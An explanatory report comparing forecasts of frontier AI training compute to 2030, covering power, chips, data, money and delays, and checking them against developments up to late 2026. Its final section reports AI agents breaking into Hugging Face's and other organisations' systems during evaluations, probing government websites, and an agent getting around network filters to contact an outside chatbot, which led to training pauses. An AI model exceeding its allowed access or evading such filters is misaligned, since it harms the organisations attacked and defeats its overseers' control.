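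Pilz and colleagues extrapolated trends in AI clusters rather than training runs. They project that the leading cluster in June 2030 will have 2 million chips with the computing power of 20 million H100s, draw 9 GW and cost $200 billion, excluding buildings. Using 8-bit numbers at 40% utilization, it could perform 1.4e29 FLOP in 100 days.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected much more in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He forecast that the largest cluster would grow tenfold every two years, reaching about 100 million H100-equivalents and 100 GW by 2030, at a cost of more than $1 trillion. On the same assumptions, a run on that cluster could use 7e29 FLOP.

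*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, comes with a compute forecast that ends in December 2027. By then the world has 100 million H100-equivalents, and the leading developer holds 15–20% of them.

Nesov, in *Slowdown After 2028*, expects a run of about 5e28 FLOP on a $140 billion system in 2028. Spending on training systems had been growing 2.35 times a year, and at that pace the 2030 system would cost $770 billion, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become a huge commercial success. If spending stops growing, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4 times a year.

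Josh You of Epoch AI gives no figure for 2030, but he expects that within a few years the leading developers' computing will stop growing faster than the world's supply.

An international panel of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes regular assessments for governments. Its *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 1–5 GW of power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raised the estimate to 4–16 GW, the same range as EPRI's forecast.

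| Forecast | Figure for 2030 | Method | First limit or main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2e29 FLOP | Trend, checked against four limits | Power, then chips |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | 100 GW cluster (about 7e29 FLOP) | Trend in clusters | Power |
| Pilz and colleagues, 2025 | 9 GW cluster (about 1.4e29 FLOP) | Trend in clusters | Power |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | None; ends in 2027 | Chip output and developers' shares | Chip output |
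| *Slowdown After 2028*, 2025 | About 1e29 FLOP | Spending and chip prices | Money, then text |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030*, 2025 | 1e29 FLOP, about 10 GW | Trend in runs | Investment |
| Epoch AI (You), 2026 | None; slower growth within a few years | Developers' share of world computing | World supply and the money to expand it |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 4–16 GW | Review of other forecasts | Investment |

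Nesov's 2030 figure starts from his projected run for 2028 and assumes two years of growth at 1.4 times a year. A commenter on his essay thought growth would slow only to about 1.56 times a year, because chip output would keep rising and chip designers would have to accept lower profits. The higher rate makes little difference by 2030, giving 1.2e29 FLOP instead of 1e29.

The forecasts agree more closely than the evidence warrants, because several share a source. Pilz and colleagues include researchers at Epoch AI and use the estimates of chip output from its 2024 study. The expert panel also relies on that study when it judges that chip production could support runs 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's, ten times what the trend requires. Aschenbrenner and Nesov worked more independently, and their figures differ by a factor of seven.

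### How Epoch AI combined its four limits

Epoch AI calculated separate ceilings for power, chips, data and delay. For power, its central case expected US data centers to grow from 40 to 90 GW by 2030, with 30 GW left after other uses. One run would get 26% of that, or about 8 GW. A run spread over many sites is limited by either this power or the links between sites, whichever allows the smaller run. If one large campus could support a larger run, the model uses the campus's limit instead. For chips, Epoch AI added up its forecast of output to 2030, assuming each year's chips would be 44% faster than the last.

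Most inputs are ranges, so Epoch AI ran a simulation that draws values from them. The lowest of the four ceilings sets the largest feasible run. The last column below comes from a rough calculation that treats each published range as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Limit | Largest run, 80% range | Chance that this limit alone rules out 2e29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2e28 to 2e30 | 50% |
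| Chips | 1e29 to 5e30 | 20% |
| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 | 18% |
| Delay | 3e30 to 1e32 | Under 0.1% |

A developer has to stay within all four limits. If the limits were independent, the chance of doing so with a 2e29 FLOP run would be 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.82, or about a third, and a run of about 1e29 FLOP would have even odds. If shortages always came together, the chance for 2e29 would be one half. Epoch AI's description of 2e29 as "likely" therefore holds only if its inputs are cautious. It assumed, for example, that power supply would grow no faster than utilities and analysts forecast, although a developer could pay for new plants.

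Epoch AI did assume a correlation of 0.5 between growth in US data center power and growth in chip output, because heavy investment would raise both. It also correlated both with the length of runs, reasoning that developers who are short of power or chips will train for longer. That implies a negative correlation, but the published table lists +0.5. If the simulation used the published sign, it tended to pair plentiful power with long runs, which widens the range at both ends.

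The model's largest omission is money, though it also leaves out experiments. Epoch AI estimated that the chips for a three-month run of 2e29 FLOP would cost about $200 billion and left open whether anyone would spend that much. It argued that the spending could be worthwhile because the world pays about $60 trillion a year for labor, and AI that captured a small part of that would repay trillions of dollars of investment.

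### How the limits affect one another

A longer run needs less power for the same amount of compute. Epoch AI's estimate of about 6 GW for a 2e29 FLOP run assumes that runs in 2030 will last three times as long as Llama 3.1 405B's 72 days. Finishing the same run in 72 days would take 17 GW. But the longer run would occupy its chips for about seven months, when they could otherwise be used to serve customers or test ideas for the next model.

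Spreading a run over several sites eases the power limit but not the chip limit. Epoch AI estimates that 2–5 GW could be available at one campus and 2–45 GW across many. The run still needs the same number of chips, or slightly more if some sit idle during communication between sites. A developer that solves its power problem this way may then be limited by chips.

Money shortens some delays much more than others. Developers can spend more to speed up construction, as xAI did with its first Memphis cluster, and Epoch AI notes in its 2025 essay on lead times that they can also apply for permits before they have the funding. Upgrading an existing chip factory takes about two years whatever the budget, partly because lithography machines arrive 12–18 months after the order. A developer that pays extra for a turbine slot or a batch of chips gets its run sooner, but another buyer waits longer.

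Chips and power also have to be available at the same time. Idle racks waste about six times as much money a year as an empty building, because the chips lose value while they sit unused. Developers therefore have good reason to start work on sites well before they need them, even if some stand partly empty because chips are late. Buyers who expect a power shortage will probably order fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand.

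Revenue from customers pays for the clusters, but serving those customers uses chips that could otherwise train models. Epoch AI argues in *AI in 2030* that growing demand should still encourage larger training runs, because a better-trained model needs less compute to give an answer of the same quality. In its example, a developer uses 1 unit of compute to train a model and 100 to serve it. Training with 10 units could cut serving to 10, reducing the total from 101 to 20. The argument holds only while more training compute keeps reducing the compute needed for serving, and only if developers can spare the chips for the larger run during a shortage.

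### The forecasts against late 2026

Enough time has passed to check the early years of several forecasts.

| Forecast | What it implied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Largest run of 1.6e26 FLOP in mid-2025 | Grok 4, at about 5e26 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | A 1 GW cluster with 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 | Colossus 2, at 1.1 GW and 1.1 million |
| Pilz and colleagues, 2025 | The same, in June 2027 | Colossus 2 got there in August 2026 |
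| *AI 2027*, 2025 | About 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025 | Chipmakers had sold about 20 million |
| *Slowdown After 2028*, 2025 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips at Abilene in 2026 | About 390,000, if its 824 MW all powers GB200s |

All five forecasts were close or too low, but their predictions from 2028 onward look less likely to hold. Aschenbrenner's 2028 cluster would draw 10 GW, almost four times what the Wisconsin site will draw at full size. Nesov's $140 billion system would equal about 15 million H100s and need about 9 GW of IT power with 2027 chips. OpenAI expects to have that much in 2029, spread over all seven of its Stargate sites. Pilz and colleagues' extrapolation reaches 5 GW in June 2029, and no site under construction comes close to that.

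Epoch AI's 2024 model seems to have assumed too little power for US AI data centers in 2030 and far too large a share for a single run, but the two errors roughly offset each other. It allowed 30 GW for all US AI data centers in 2030, though the US probably already had around 20 GW at the end of 2025, out of about 30 GW worldwide. Suppose the US has 145 GW in 2028, in line with Patel's forecast for the world. A developer that had a fifth of that, gave half to research, and put half of the research share into one run would have about 7 GW for the run, close to Epoch AI's central estimate of 8 GW for 2030.

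### Fourfold or 2.5-fold growth?

If training compute grows fourfold a year from the 5e26 FLOP used for Grok 4 in July 2025, the largest run would reach about 2.6e29 FLOP by early 2030. With 2.5-fold annual growth, it would reach about 3e28. The table compares both paths with what the largest single site could do in 72 days at 40% utilization. The comparison assumes that the site holds chips from the previous year, that chips improve 40% a year from those at Colossus 2, and that one run uses all the chips at the site. The 2030 site is hypothetical, extrapolated from the Wisconsin site at 1.5-fold annual growth, the slower rate that Epoch AI fitted to planned sites.

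| Date | Fourfold growth | 2.5-fold growth | Largest site |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 3e27 | 1.7e27 | 5.5e27 (Colossus 2) |
| May 2028 | 2.5e28 | 7e27 | 1.9e28 (Wisconsin) |
| Early 2030 | 2.6e29 | 3e28 | 7e28 (about 4.5 GW of IT power) |

Hardware does not yet keep developers from following the faster growth path. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. You cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026, which, with better chips, would mean another year of roughly fourfold growth. Training runs also use only a small part of developers' computing capacity, so they can grow faster than that capacity for a while.

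The case for the slower path rests on what happens after 2027, when Wall Street expects the cloud companies' spending to level off. Sales of AI computing power have already grown at about the slower rate since 2024. The cloud companies' rising spending and the falling price of computing together give a little less, about 2.2-fold growth a year. In the table, a developer would need almost four of the largest sites to stay on the fourfold path in early 2030, or a run of nearly nine months at one of them.

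Published runs don't show whether training compute is following the fourfold path or the 2.5-fold path. If Patel's account is right, Anthropic's Mythos took at most about 8e26 FLOP of pre-training, possibly around the end of 2025. By then, the fourfold path required 1e27 FLOP and the 2.5-fold path 8e26. Reinforcement learning on the same scale as the pre-training would put Mythos above both, but Anthropic hasn't said how much it did.

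If the compute used in the largest training run grew threefold a year from 5e26 FLOP, it would reach Epoch AI's original figure of 2e29 FLOP by December 2030. With 2.5-fold growth, it would reach about 8e28 FLOP by then.

### When developers choose to stop

Epoch AI's four ceilings assume that a developer with the means to train a larger model will do so. In 2026 the two leading developers deliberately paused some of their training. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra*. After finding that its own models had breached three organisations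 during evaluations, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around the network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards, but it had not announced a restart by early October. It had also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according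 to Reuters.

Pauses of this length barely change a forecast for 2030. If a pause delayed the whole trend of fourfold annual growth, two weeks would make the largest run on a given date about 5% smaller, three months 29% and a year 75%. These figures overstate the effect because neither company announced a halt to construction, so the clusters keep growing during a pause and the next run can use all the new chips. A pause would lower the 2030 figure if it were still in force then, or if it lasted long enough for investors to stop paying for new sites.

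Repeated short stops could matter more for the long runs that developers need when power is scarce. Five two-week stops would take 70 days and almost a quarter of the computing from a 300-day run.

*AI in 2030* lists tight regulation and a loss of investor confidence among the most likely reasons for growth to depart from its trend, but doesn't estimate how likely either is. Voluntary restraint is also hard to quantify. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it would no longer pause without a clear lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to coordinate how fast they advance. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him, but neither proposed a maximum size for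 a training run.
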